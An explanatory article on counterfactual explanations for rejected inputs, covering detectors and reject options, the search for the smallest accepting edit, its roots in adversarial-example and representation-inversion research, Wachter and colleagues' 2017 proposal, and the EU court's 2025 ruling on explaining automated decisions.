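# Counterfactual explanations of rejected inputs: smallest edits that lead to an accepted prototype

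## What it means to explain a rejection by a small edit

A counterfactual explanation of a rejected input is a slightly changed version of that input which the same system accepts. The difference between the two versions explains the rejection by showing one change that would have led to acceptance. The method is part of explainable artificial intelligence, which studies how to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. It applies to any detector, which is a model or rule that accepts or rejects an input, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, is a detector if it can also reject an input instead of classifying it. A monitor that flags unfamiliar camera images in a car is also a detector.

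Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, trained a classifier to distinguish seven German speed-limit signs, from 30 to 120 km/h, and gave each image a "competency" score, which estimates how likely the classifier is to get that image right. They then degraded high-scoring images, in some cases by overexposing them, until the score fell below a threshold. A system that acts only on scores above the threshold would reject these images. The low score indicates that something is wrong with an image but doesn't identify the problem. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have had to be different for the system to accept the image. For an overexposed sign, a good explanation is the same sign at normal brightness, and some of the search methods that Pohland and Tomlin tried return roughly that.

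Most detectors do not explain a rejection by a small edit. Many of the most accurate ones give no reason at all, as Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, so a human operator has little to act on.

The usual alternative is a heatmap, which colours the regions of an image that counted most towards the decision. Heatmaps work well when the problem is in one place, such as an unknown object on the road, but less well when it affects the whole image, as overexposure does. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced a system for generating counterfactual images, argues that a heatmap can show which areas to change but not how to change them, and that it handles properties like size and colour badly. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a detector learned that red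 digits are normal and so is the digit one in any colour. When the detector was given a green seven, the heatmap highlighted the seven's horizontal bar but didn't show that the colour also mattered. The counterfactuals included a green one, made by removing the bar, and a red seven, made by changing the colour, and the detector accepts either.

### How detectors reject

One old rule for rejecting inputs, called a reject option, has the classifier compute a probability for every class and answer with the most probable one only if that probability reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold should reduce wrong answers and certainly increases refusals. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) trace this rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. They distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the input lies in a region in which classes overlap, from novelty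 rejection, where the training data were thin or absent. The edit that explains the rejection ought to differ between the two. It has to turn a smudged sign that could read 30 or 80 into a clearer 30 or a clearer 80, but it has to turn a photograph of a kangaroo into a road sign.

Class probabilities are a poor guide to novelty. Pohland and Tomlin note that the top probability tends to be very close to 1 and is least reliable on data unlike the training set. An ordinary input near the border between classes can also get a low top probability and be mistaken for a novel one. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that distance-based detectors handle this case better.

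Those detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, but rarely pixel by pixel. An encoder network, which may be part of the detector or a separate model, first turns the input into a representation, the list of numbers computed at one of the network's inner layers. The detector then compares this representation with stored ones. It may use the distance to the nearest training examples or to a prototype, a reference point such as the average representation of all training images of one class. If the distance is too large, the detector labels the input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

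How well this works depends heavily on the encoder. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared 16 existing detectors across five pairings of network and dataset. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input, so guessing gives 50%. A nearest-neighbour detector reached 81.5% with one network but 44.8% with another, which is worse than guessing. An explanation of its rejections with the second network could be accurate and still describe a useless rule.

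Other detectors compute an anomaly score and reject an input when its score is high. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two common methods. One fits a model of how probable different inputs are and gives improbable inputs a high score. The other trains a network to reproduce normal inputs and uses the reproduction error as the score, since a network trained only on normal images should reproduce strange ones badly. A third approach, among those that Liznerski and colleagues set out to explain, trains an encoder to place normal data close to a fixed centre, which is in effect a single prototype for everything normal, and uses the distance from that centre as the score.

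Activation monitors use a cruder method. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) recorded the values that inner neurons take during training and rejected any input whose values fell outside the recorded boxes. The simplest version, described in Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), stores a minimum and a maximum for each neuron and raises a warning if even one neuron leaves its range. Cheng tried such monitors on a laboratory race track, where they detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, but also gave a false alarm on 0.62% of ordinary inputs. Widening the ranges to allow for small disturbances of the training images cut the false alarm rate to 0.125%, with roughly the same detection rate. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes two further ways to loosen the rule, which are adding a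 fixed safety margin around each range and tolerating a few neurons outside their ranges.

With this kind of monitor, we know the cause of a rejection immediately in one sense, for example that neuron 214's activation was too high, but people can't use that information. An edit to the image translates the cause into a change a person can see.

Real systems combine these elements. Pohland and Tomlin's competency score multiplies the top class probability by the chance, estimated from a reproduction error, that the image resembles the training data.

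### The search problem

Write the input as x, the detector's score as S and its threshold as τ, and let the detector accept when S(x) ≥ τ. (Anomaly scores run the other way, so flip the sign.) The decision boundary is the set of points at which the decision changes. An edit δ is whatever one adds to x, and the explanation is the solution to this problem:

minimise the size of δ, subject to S(x + δ) ≥ τ.

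The accepted input x + δ is the counterfactual. For an ordinary classifier, the condition is instead that the model assigns x + δ a different class from x, which is the definition Stoica and colleagues use.

Few methods solve the problem in exactly this form. Most replace the strict condition with a penalty and minimise a sum, which Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, give in general terms as

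loss(x + δ) + λ · cost(x + δ).

The loss is large when the model's output is far from the desired one. The penalty is large when the counterfactual has an undesirable property, typically a long distance from x, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Starting from the original input, the search computes how a tiny change to each feature would alter the weighted sum, takes a small step in the direction that lowers it most, and repeats. Pohland and Tomlin's simplest method applies this search to the pixels and stops when the score passes the threshold or the step limit is reached. With a deep network, the search usually finds a small edit, but without proof that it is the smallest. Later methods add more terms to the penalty, including one that pulls the representation of x + δ towards a prototype of the desired class.

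### A worked example

Which edit is smallest can depend on how we measure size, and two features are enough to show this. Suppose a detector accepts an input (a, b) when 3a + 4b − 10 ≥ 0. It rejects (0, 0), where the left side is −10.

The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 10. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so the edit moves in the direction (3, 4). A step of t times (3, 4) raises 3a + 4b by 9t + 16t = 25t. It has to rise by 10, so t = 0.4, and the smallest edit by straight-line distance is (1.2, 1.6), with length √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2.

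That edit changes both features. Someone who wants to change as few features as possible can change only b, raising it to 2.5, since 4 × 2.5 = 10. This edit is longer, 2.5 instead of 2.

| Edit (a, b) | Features changed | Sum of changes | Straight-line length | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2.8 | **2** | 1.6 |
| (0, 2.5) | **1** | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1.43, 1.43) | 2 | 2.86 | 2.02 | **1.43** |
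| (3.33, 0) | **1** | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Bold marks the smallest edit or edits under each measure of size. The sum of changes, called the L1 norm, is smallest for (0, 2.5), which puts the whole change into b, because adding a unit to b raises the score by 4 and adding a unit to a raises it by only 3. That is why *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the L1 norm as a bridge between measuring distance and counting features. If we only count changed features, (0, 2.5), (3.33, 0) and (0, 100) tie, because each changes one.

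The shortest edit also depends on the units. If b is recorded in units a tenth the size, its values become ten times larger, and the same detector accepts when 3a + 0.4b ≥ 10. The shortest edit is now about (3.28, 0.44), nearly all of it in a. Benchmarks therefore rescale features to a common range before measuring edits. This makes comparisons fair, but it is still a choice about which changes count as equal in size.

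None of these answers is the true one. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, find that published methods differ mainly in how they define closeness. Some minimise the set of changed features and others minimise a distance. Raising a to 3.33 would also have worked, so a reader who sees only "raise b to 2.5" may wrongly conclude that a does not matter.

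The edit is also not a general rule. Setting b to 2.5 gets the input accepted when a is 0, but when a is −1, the left side is −3 and the detector still rejects the input. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can meet three conditions together, which are always returning an answer, building it only from values that the input lacks, and guaranteeing that those values change the decision whatever the other features are. Nearly all existing methods do not meet the last condition.

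### Five properties and their conflicts

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly by five properties, including validity, closeness and sparsity. Validity means that the edited input gets the wanted decision. Closeness, which many papers call proximity, means that the edit is small under a stated distance. Sparsity means that the edit changes few features, and the standard measure is the number changed. People want sparsity because it makes the explanation easier to read. Keshtmand and colleagues (2023) observe in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* that when every feature shifts a little, it becomes hard to see what any one of them does.

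A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like real data of the class it is meant to join. In the linear example, suppose accepted inputs typically lie around (4, 2). The shortest edit lands 2.8 away from that point and the one-feature edit lands 4.0 away, so here the sparser edit gives the less typical result. Moving from (0, 0) straight towards (4, 2) crosses the boundary at (2, 1), an edit of length 2.24 instead of 2. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues plot the same effect for a linear loan classifier on synthetic data. The counterfactuals are valid, but they cluster just past the boundary, visibly apart from the applicants who got loans.

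*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual as faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data, and as plausible if it is consistent with the data itself. The two properties coincide only if the model has learned the data well. A valid counterfactual may still be unfaithful, because many very different inputs can get the same decision.

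Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under one protocol and found that none was best on every property. Among the methods that explain single decisions, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, though they may fall where real data are scarce. Two methods that use a generative model (a model of how the data are distributed) produced counterfactuals that were almost always valid and lay among typical data, but farther from the original input. The benchmark probably gives an advantage to one of these two, PPCEF, which searches with the same type of density model that the benchmark uses to score plausibility. A similar trade-off appears with rejected traffic signs, where Pohland and Tomlin's least visible edits were also among the least realistic.

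Some desirable properties of counterfactuals are compatible. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets and reports that methods that changed few features also tended to stay close to the original input. In that comparison, aiming for diversity, which means offering several different counterfactuals for one input, reduced plausibility.

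The hardest conflict is between plausibility and faithfulness. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues illustrate it by using three methods to turn a handwritten nine into a seven for a simple digit classifier. All three produced images that the classifier labelled "seven" with very high predicted probability. One method used a separate generative model, and its image looks much more like a seven than the others do, but some of that resemblance may come from the generative model and not from the classifier. The method that optimized only for closeness produced an image that a person can hardly tell from the original nine. This image satisfies the definition of a counterfactual, but it also appears to be an adversarial example, which is an input changed so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference, yet the model gets it wrong.

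## Before 2017: smallest boundary crossings and matched representations

The search for the smallest edit that changes a decision comes from research into how image classifiers fail, where researchers treated it as a defect if a small edit could change the decision. Editing an input until its representation matches a target comes from research into what information a network retains about an image. In both cases, the researchers were studying networks rather than explaining individual decisions.

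### The smallest edit that changes the class

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little an image has to change before a classifier gets it wrong. For an image x and a wrong class l, they posed this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = l.

Here f(x) is the class that the network assigns to x, ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of the edit, and every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead,

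c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l),

and searched for a weight c at which the result landed in class l. Counterfactual searches still use this kind of sum, with λ in place of c.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding an edit for every image tried. On AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The network labelled all the edited photographs printed in the paper "ostrich".

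Random noise does not have the same effect. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, adversarial edits with an average distortion of 0.058 made it misclassify every training digit, while random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors. So the direction of an edit matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets that lie close to almost every image but that random sampling is very unlikely to find.

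They also fed the digits edited for one network to other networks. The error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. An edit that crosses one model's boundary may therefore leave another model's decision unchanged, even when both learned the same task.

Some of the classifiers in these tests were linear, and equally small edits made them misclassify inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers share this weakness, which researchers had often attributed to deep networks in particular. The linear case is convenient to analyze because it requires only arithmetic.

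### Why a tiny edit is enough

Suppose a classifier adds up an input's 10,000 features with weights of +1 or −1. Adding 0.01 to every feature with weight +1 and subtracting 0.01 from every feature with weight −1 raises the sum by 100, because each of the 10,000 changes raises it by 0.01. The length of the edit is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.

If we choose the signs at random instead, the edit has the same length, but most of its effects cancel. The sum then typically moves by about 1, a hundredth as far as the deliberately chosen edit moves it.

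The advantage grows with the number of features. With n features, an edit of length 1 can shift the sum by √n, which is 10 for a hundred features and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 values. Each value in that image changes by less than one brightness step. Real networks have unequal weights and aren't linear, but every neuron starts from a weighted sum of this kind, so tiny changes can add up to move a representation as well as a final score.

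### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted a fast and accurate way to measure how far an image lies from the decision boundary. They started from the linear case, where the shortest edit has an exact formula. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at f(x) = 0, then

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

For the earlier example, with weights (3, 4) and a score of −10, the formula again gives the edit (1.2, 1.6). The paper also gives a version that minimises the largest single change. This version moves every feature by the same amount, here 10 / (3 + 4) = 1.43, which is the third row of the earlier table.

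A network's score isn't linear, so DeepFool approximates it repeatedly:

1. At the current point, compute how fast the score changes with each feature, and use these rates as the weights of a linear approximation.
2. Apply the formula to jump to the boundary of the approximation.
3. If the class has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The edit is the sum of all the jumps. Because the search can end exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final edit by 2% to cross it. With more than two classes, the method computes the distance to the approximate boundary of each other class and jumps towards the nearest one, so the user does not choose which class the edited image ends up in.

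The jumps can produce a longer edit than necessary. Suppose a detector accepts inputs with positive features a and b when ab ≥ 4, and the search starts from (1, 1), where the score ab − 4 is −3. The score there rises at rate 1 with either feature, so the linear approximation has weights (1, 1) and the formula gives an edit of (1.5, 1.5). The detector accepts the result, (2.5, 2.5), and the search stops after an edit of length 2.12. But the detector would also have accepted (2, 2), at a distance of only 1.41. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the shortest edit.

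On GoogLeNet, a network trained on photographs, DeepFool's average edit was 0.19% of the image's length. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of equal size in every pixel, needed 4.7%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler method, because it used one step size for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, while DeepFool fits its edit to each image. On a network for small colour images, DeepFool's edits were 2.3% of image length and those from Szegedy and colleagues' search were 2.4%, but DeepFool took about a second per image and the older search took more than 50.

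Handwritten digits needed much larger edits, 11% to 20% of image length. The photographs have nearly 200 times as many pixel values as the digits, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

DeepFool solves the same problem as a search for the closest counterfactual, but for nearly the opposite purpose. The goal was a classifier for which even the shortest edit is long, so a short edit counted against the network. After 2019, researchers began to dispute whether such an edit can also count as an explanation.

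### Many inputs, one representation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to recover an image from its representation alone. Write Φ(x) for the representation of x at some layer and Φ₀ for the representation of the original photograph. Starting from random noise, they searched for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λ · R(x).

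The term R(x) is small for images that resemble natural ones in simple ways. It keeps pixel values within a normal range and discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

They applied this to every layer of a network much like AlexNet, using 100 photographs. The early layers gave back nearly the original photograph, and the later convolutional layers gave increasingly blurred but still faithful versions. From the deepest layers, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes, although the network's representations of these pictures were nearly the same as that of the original.

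Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The input to such a network has about 154,600 values and one of its deep layers has only 4,096, which means that many images must share a representation. For example, suppose an input has three features (a, b, c) and its representation is (a + b, b + c). The inputs (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0) all have the representation (2, 2), so they can't be distinguished from the representation alone.

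It is also useful for different images to share a representation, since a flamingo is still a flamingo if it moves to the left. But a network may discard differences that people would notice. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced the weight on R(x), the search still found images that matched the representation very well, but they barely resembled natural images. At the last layer, these images matched better than the more natural-looking ones, with an average error of 5.3% against 8.5%. The recognisable reconstructions owed part of their appearance to R(x), which came from the experimenters rather than the network.

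The problem is older than deep networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite a 2011 result on SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing image patches, in which added noise gave any two images nearly identical SIFT descriptions. They point out that such noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. That is a fair reply about how a representation behaves on photographs, but it is less reassuring for a search, which can also reach unlikely inputs.

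### Matching another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, combined a matched representation with a small edit. They took a source photograph and a guide photograph from a different class, and looked for an image I that solves

minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖², subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < δ.

Here φ is the representation at a chosen layer, and δ is the most any single colour value may change, not the edit itself. δ is usually 10 out of 255, a change people can hardly notice. The objective contains no class label.

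The search worked on almost any pair of photographs. In a test on 100 random pairs, using the 4,096-value layer of Caffenet, a close copy of AlexNet, the network never assigned the edited image to the source's class and assigned it to the guide's class in 95% of cases. Five other networks assigned it to the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases. The guide was never visible in the edited photographs.

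The edited image's representation ended up close to the guide's. With a cap of 10, the distance between them averaged 12% of the original distance between source and guide. With a cap of 5, it averaged 32%. In 71% of pairs, the edited image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images.

Sabour and colleagues then checked whether these representations were otherwise unusual. They compared each one with the representations of real images around the guide, using a statistical model of the neighbourhood and a measure of the directions to nearby points. On both tests, the edited images' representations resembled those of the real images, unlike the representations produced by edits optimised only to change the class, as in Szegedy and colleagues' work. Matching a representation is thus a stricter requirement than changing the class, but an edit can still meet it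 without visibly changing the image.

If a detector judges inputs by their distance from a prototype, a search that only reduces that distance may return a picture that looks exactly like the rejected one, so a person would learn nothing about what was wrong. Checking that the counterfactual's representation is typical would not reveal this problem, because the edited photographs also passed that check.

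Sabour and colleagues also ran Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion on their edited images. Reconstructions from the deep layers resembled the guide image, although the edited images looked like the source. So a search for an image with nearly the same representation can produce one that looks like the source or the guide, depending on where the search starts and what it penalises.

Accumulated tiny changes explain only part of this. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source, the search removed at most about a fifth of the distance to the guide, far less than with the real network. Training doesn't fully explain it either. In an untrained network with random orthonormal weights, the search at the same deep layer and with the same cap again left 12% of the distance. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the structure of deep networks is a significant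 factor, but leave the underlying reason open.

With low-resolution images and handwritten digits, the search often failed unless the cap was high enough for traces of the guide to become visible. A matched representation is also specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the edited images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

### Networks trained to resist small edits

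Adversarial training changes the results considerably. An inner search finds the small edit to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the edited image. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one network this way and another normally, then repeated the matching experiment on both without limiting the size of the edit.

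The result usually still looked like the source with the normal network, but it resembled the target in its main features when the network was adversarially trained. This resemblance also appeared for targets from classes the network had never seen and for searches that began from noise.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited the length of the edit. A short edit was enough to bring the source's representation close to the target's in the normal network, but the adversarially trained network required a limit far larger than the edits used in training. Under a tight limit the match was poor, but some visible features of the target still appeared.

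Part of this follows directly from the training. If no short edit can move the representation far, a large move needs a long edit. But that doesn't explain why these edits were meaningful rather than noise. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the training makes the network ignore changes that people also ignore, which pushes it towards features that people use.

Their evidence on appearance consists mostly of example pictures. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could classify images and sounds optimised to match a real example at a given layer. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), participants could often classify matches from early layers but were close to chance on those from deep layers. Adversarial training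 helped more than any other remedy but didn't close the gap. Visible similarity to the target is therefore a matter of degree, even for robust networks.

More recent encoders behave in much the same way. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a widely used encoder that places images and captions in one representation space. They optimised a grey image to match a photograph's representation. The standard encoder produced only noise, while an adversarially trained version produced a recognisable picture of the photograph's subject. Adversarial training also improved agreement with people about which of two images is more like a third, raising accuracy from 85.1% to 91.1% for one encoder, but it reduced accuracy at ordinary classification.

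The effect extends to text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) recovered sentences from their representations and got better results on every measure with robust encoders, although the word order was often wrong. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also found that, in networks trained on faces, the directions in which a search would edit the image generally had more recognisable structure when the network was more robust. In adversarially trained networks, these directions traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

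Standard encoders still have this problem. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) edited white images to match class prototypes in DINOv3, a recent image encoder. Each prototype was the average representation of 50 photographs. The edits changed about 0.6% of the colour values, so the images stayed almost entirely white. Their median similarity to the prototype was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for real photographs of the class, though their mean similarity was somewhat lower than that of the photographs. In 86% of cases, the nearly blank image was closer to its intended prototype than to any of the other 999. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the class, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering, which suggests that the two matches lie in separate regions.

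Swapping a robust encoder into an existing detector doesn't help explain that detector, because the explanation would then describe a different model. Two studies obtained recognisable images without necessarily retraining anything. One of them, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), confirms that images matched to a single network's late layers are unrecognisable, but finds that matching several networks at once can produce natural-looking images. It judges recognisability by whether classifiers give the matched image the same label as the original, which is weaker evidence than a test on people. An image that matches several networks also reveals less about the quirks of any one of them, and those quirks may be why a particular detector rejected the input.

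Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, kept a single ordinary network and changed how the search chooses its direction. Many neurons output zero when their weighted sum is negative, and the usual calculation then ignores them. Satkiewicz and colleagues let these neurons contribute a little to the direction, without changing the network's decisions. Ten steps towards the class "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches, whereas the usual search added mostly noise. Some of the noise in ordinary edits may therefore come from the search and not from what the network has learned. But the method takes a fixed number of steps and doesn't look for the shortest edit, so a clearly visible beak shows little about how near the decision boundary was.

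## 2017: the smallest change is proposed as an explanation

By 2017 researchers had good methods for finding the smallest edit that changes a classifier's decision, and mostly used them to show how fragile classifiers are. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving that edit to the person affected by the decision as an explanation. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000.

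The 2017 paper names one close forerunner in machine learning, a method by Martens and Provost that removed words from a web page until a classifier stopped labelling it as adult content. The method could not add words or handle continuous quantities such as income.

The proposal came out of a disagreement among lawyers over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not, since the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding preamble. They still wanted companies to explain decisions, whether favourable or not, even when a human had taken part.

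They argue that an explanation should help a person understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result next time. The loan example serves all three aims. The applicant learns that her income counted. If the lender recorded it wrongly, she has grounds to contest the refusal without checking every record the lender holds. If the figure is right, she can judge whether a pay rise makes it worth applying again, provided the lender hasn't changed its model by then.

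### Possible worlds and a closed model

Wachter and colleagues took their justification from the philosophy of knowledge. Many philosophers think that knowledge takes more than true belief. One proposed condition, sensitivity, is that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. To test this, we imagine the nearest possible world in which the belief is false, meaning the one that differs least from the real world.

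The 2017 paper adapts this condition. If a system believes p, and would stop believing p if some other fact q were false, then q explains the belief. For example, if someone trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains the trust, even though it has no bearing on whether she deserves it. A counterfactual explanation likewise describes what the model responds to, so it can be true even if the model responds to something irrelevant.

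The explanation also keeps the model's inner workings hidden, because it describes only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. Wachter and colleagues doubted that seeing those workings would help a layperson, since even their small test network has 941 weights. Companies also have reasons to hide them, such as protecting trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the system.

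The usual alternative at the time was to approximate the complicated model near the input with a simple one. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with a curve in one variable, asking what value would bring the score down to −10. A straight line fitted tightly at the starting point gives −2.5, but the real score at that value is 91.5. The counterfactual search finds 2.15, which does bring the score down to −10.

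### The objective

Write x for the original input, x′ for the counterfactual, f for the model's score and y′ for the score we want. The search looks for

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

This is the same kind of weighted sum as before, with d as the distance between the two inputs. But here λ multiplies the score term instead of the distance, so raising it gives the target more weight relative to closeness. The search solves for x′ with a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

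Suppose the score equals a single feature, the applicant is at 0 and the target is 10. The search minimises λ(x′ − 10)² + |x′|. When λ is 0.05 or less, any move from 0 adds more to the distance term than it takes off the squared term, so x′ stays at 0. Above that, the best x′ is 10 − 1/(2λ), which is 5 for λ = 0.1, 9.5 for λ = 1 and 9.95 for λ = 10. If the system accepts scores of 9 or more, the edit found at λ = 1 is accepted but is 0.5 longer than necessary, because the squared term keeps shrinking until the score reaches 10.

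### Why the distance is weighted

For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

A feature's MAD is the median distance of its values in the data from their median. If five applicants earn 20, 28, 30, 35 and 200 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 2, 0, 5 and 170, and the MAD is 5. A rise of £5,000 therefore counts as one unit of change. The standard deviation is about 69, almost entirely because of the one rich applicant, and dividing by it would make the same rise count as only about 0.07 units.

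Dividing by the MAD puts features with different units on a common scale and penalizes changes less in features that vary a lot between people. Adding absolute changes tends to limit the edit to a few features, as the earlier two-feature example showed. Wachter and colleagues wanted short explanations and called this distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for each use.

### Law students and diabetes patients

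Their first test used a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. The predictions are scaled so that 0 is average. For each of five students, they searched for inputs that would have given a prediction of 0. The table shows the results under three distances, with GPA first and LSAT score second.

| Student's race and prediction | Actual values | Squared changes, unscaled | Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute changes, scaled by MAD |
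|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| White, 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| Black, −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| Black, −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| White, −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The unscaled distance produced absurd grades such as 8.4 and −1.6. GPA covers a much narrower range than the exam score, so even a huge change in GPA added little to the distance. With the MAD distance, GPA stayed the same and only the exam score and, for two students, race had to change. The first two students were already above average, so their counterfactuals explain a good prediction by showing what would have lowered it.

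In the data, race is 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first searches returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer result. Both black students' counterfactuals then changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network's predictions are independent of race, because the white students' counterfactuals leave it unchanged and come from the same network.

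The second test used a network that estimates diabetes risk from eight measurements of women of Pima heritage. The search aimed for a risk of 0.5 and kept each value within the range of the training data. One woman would have scored 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3, and another with a level of 169.5. A third needed both a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. The scores of 0.51 show that the search stopped once it was close enough to its target, which might leave a patient on the wrong side if 0.5 were a real cut-off.

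### What they conceded

Wachter and colleagues accepted that there are usually several counterfactuals and that the closest may not be the most useful. It might involve changing a fact that is correct and that the person can't change, even though changing another would also have worked. They recommended offering a varied set of counterfactuals, which they found by starting the search from different random points. They left the choice of distance measure and the number of counterfactuals to later work.

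Amgoud and Cooper distinguish sufficient reasons, which are changes that would produce a different decision, from necessary reasons, without which the decision would have been different. Sufficient reasons always exist in their framework, but there can be very many of them. Necessary reasons are more concise but may not exist.

The 2017 paper also acknowledges the resemblance to adversarial examples, describing DeepFool's smallest class-changing edit as "a counterfactual by a different name". Wachter and colleagues thought such edits made poor explanations because the usual distances spread tiny changes over many features, and because the edited images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images and so do not come from a "possible world". They concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for images, a problem that later critics examined in much more depth.

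### What EU law now requires

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to a general description of the system. The EU's highest court has since read it more generously.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and supplied a score that suggested very good credit. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this breached the GDPR, and a second court, asked to enforce that ruling, wanted to know what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

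In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could find an explanation clear enough if it told CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court wrote that this "could in particular be appropriate".

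Companies also cannot withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

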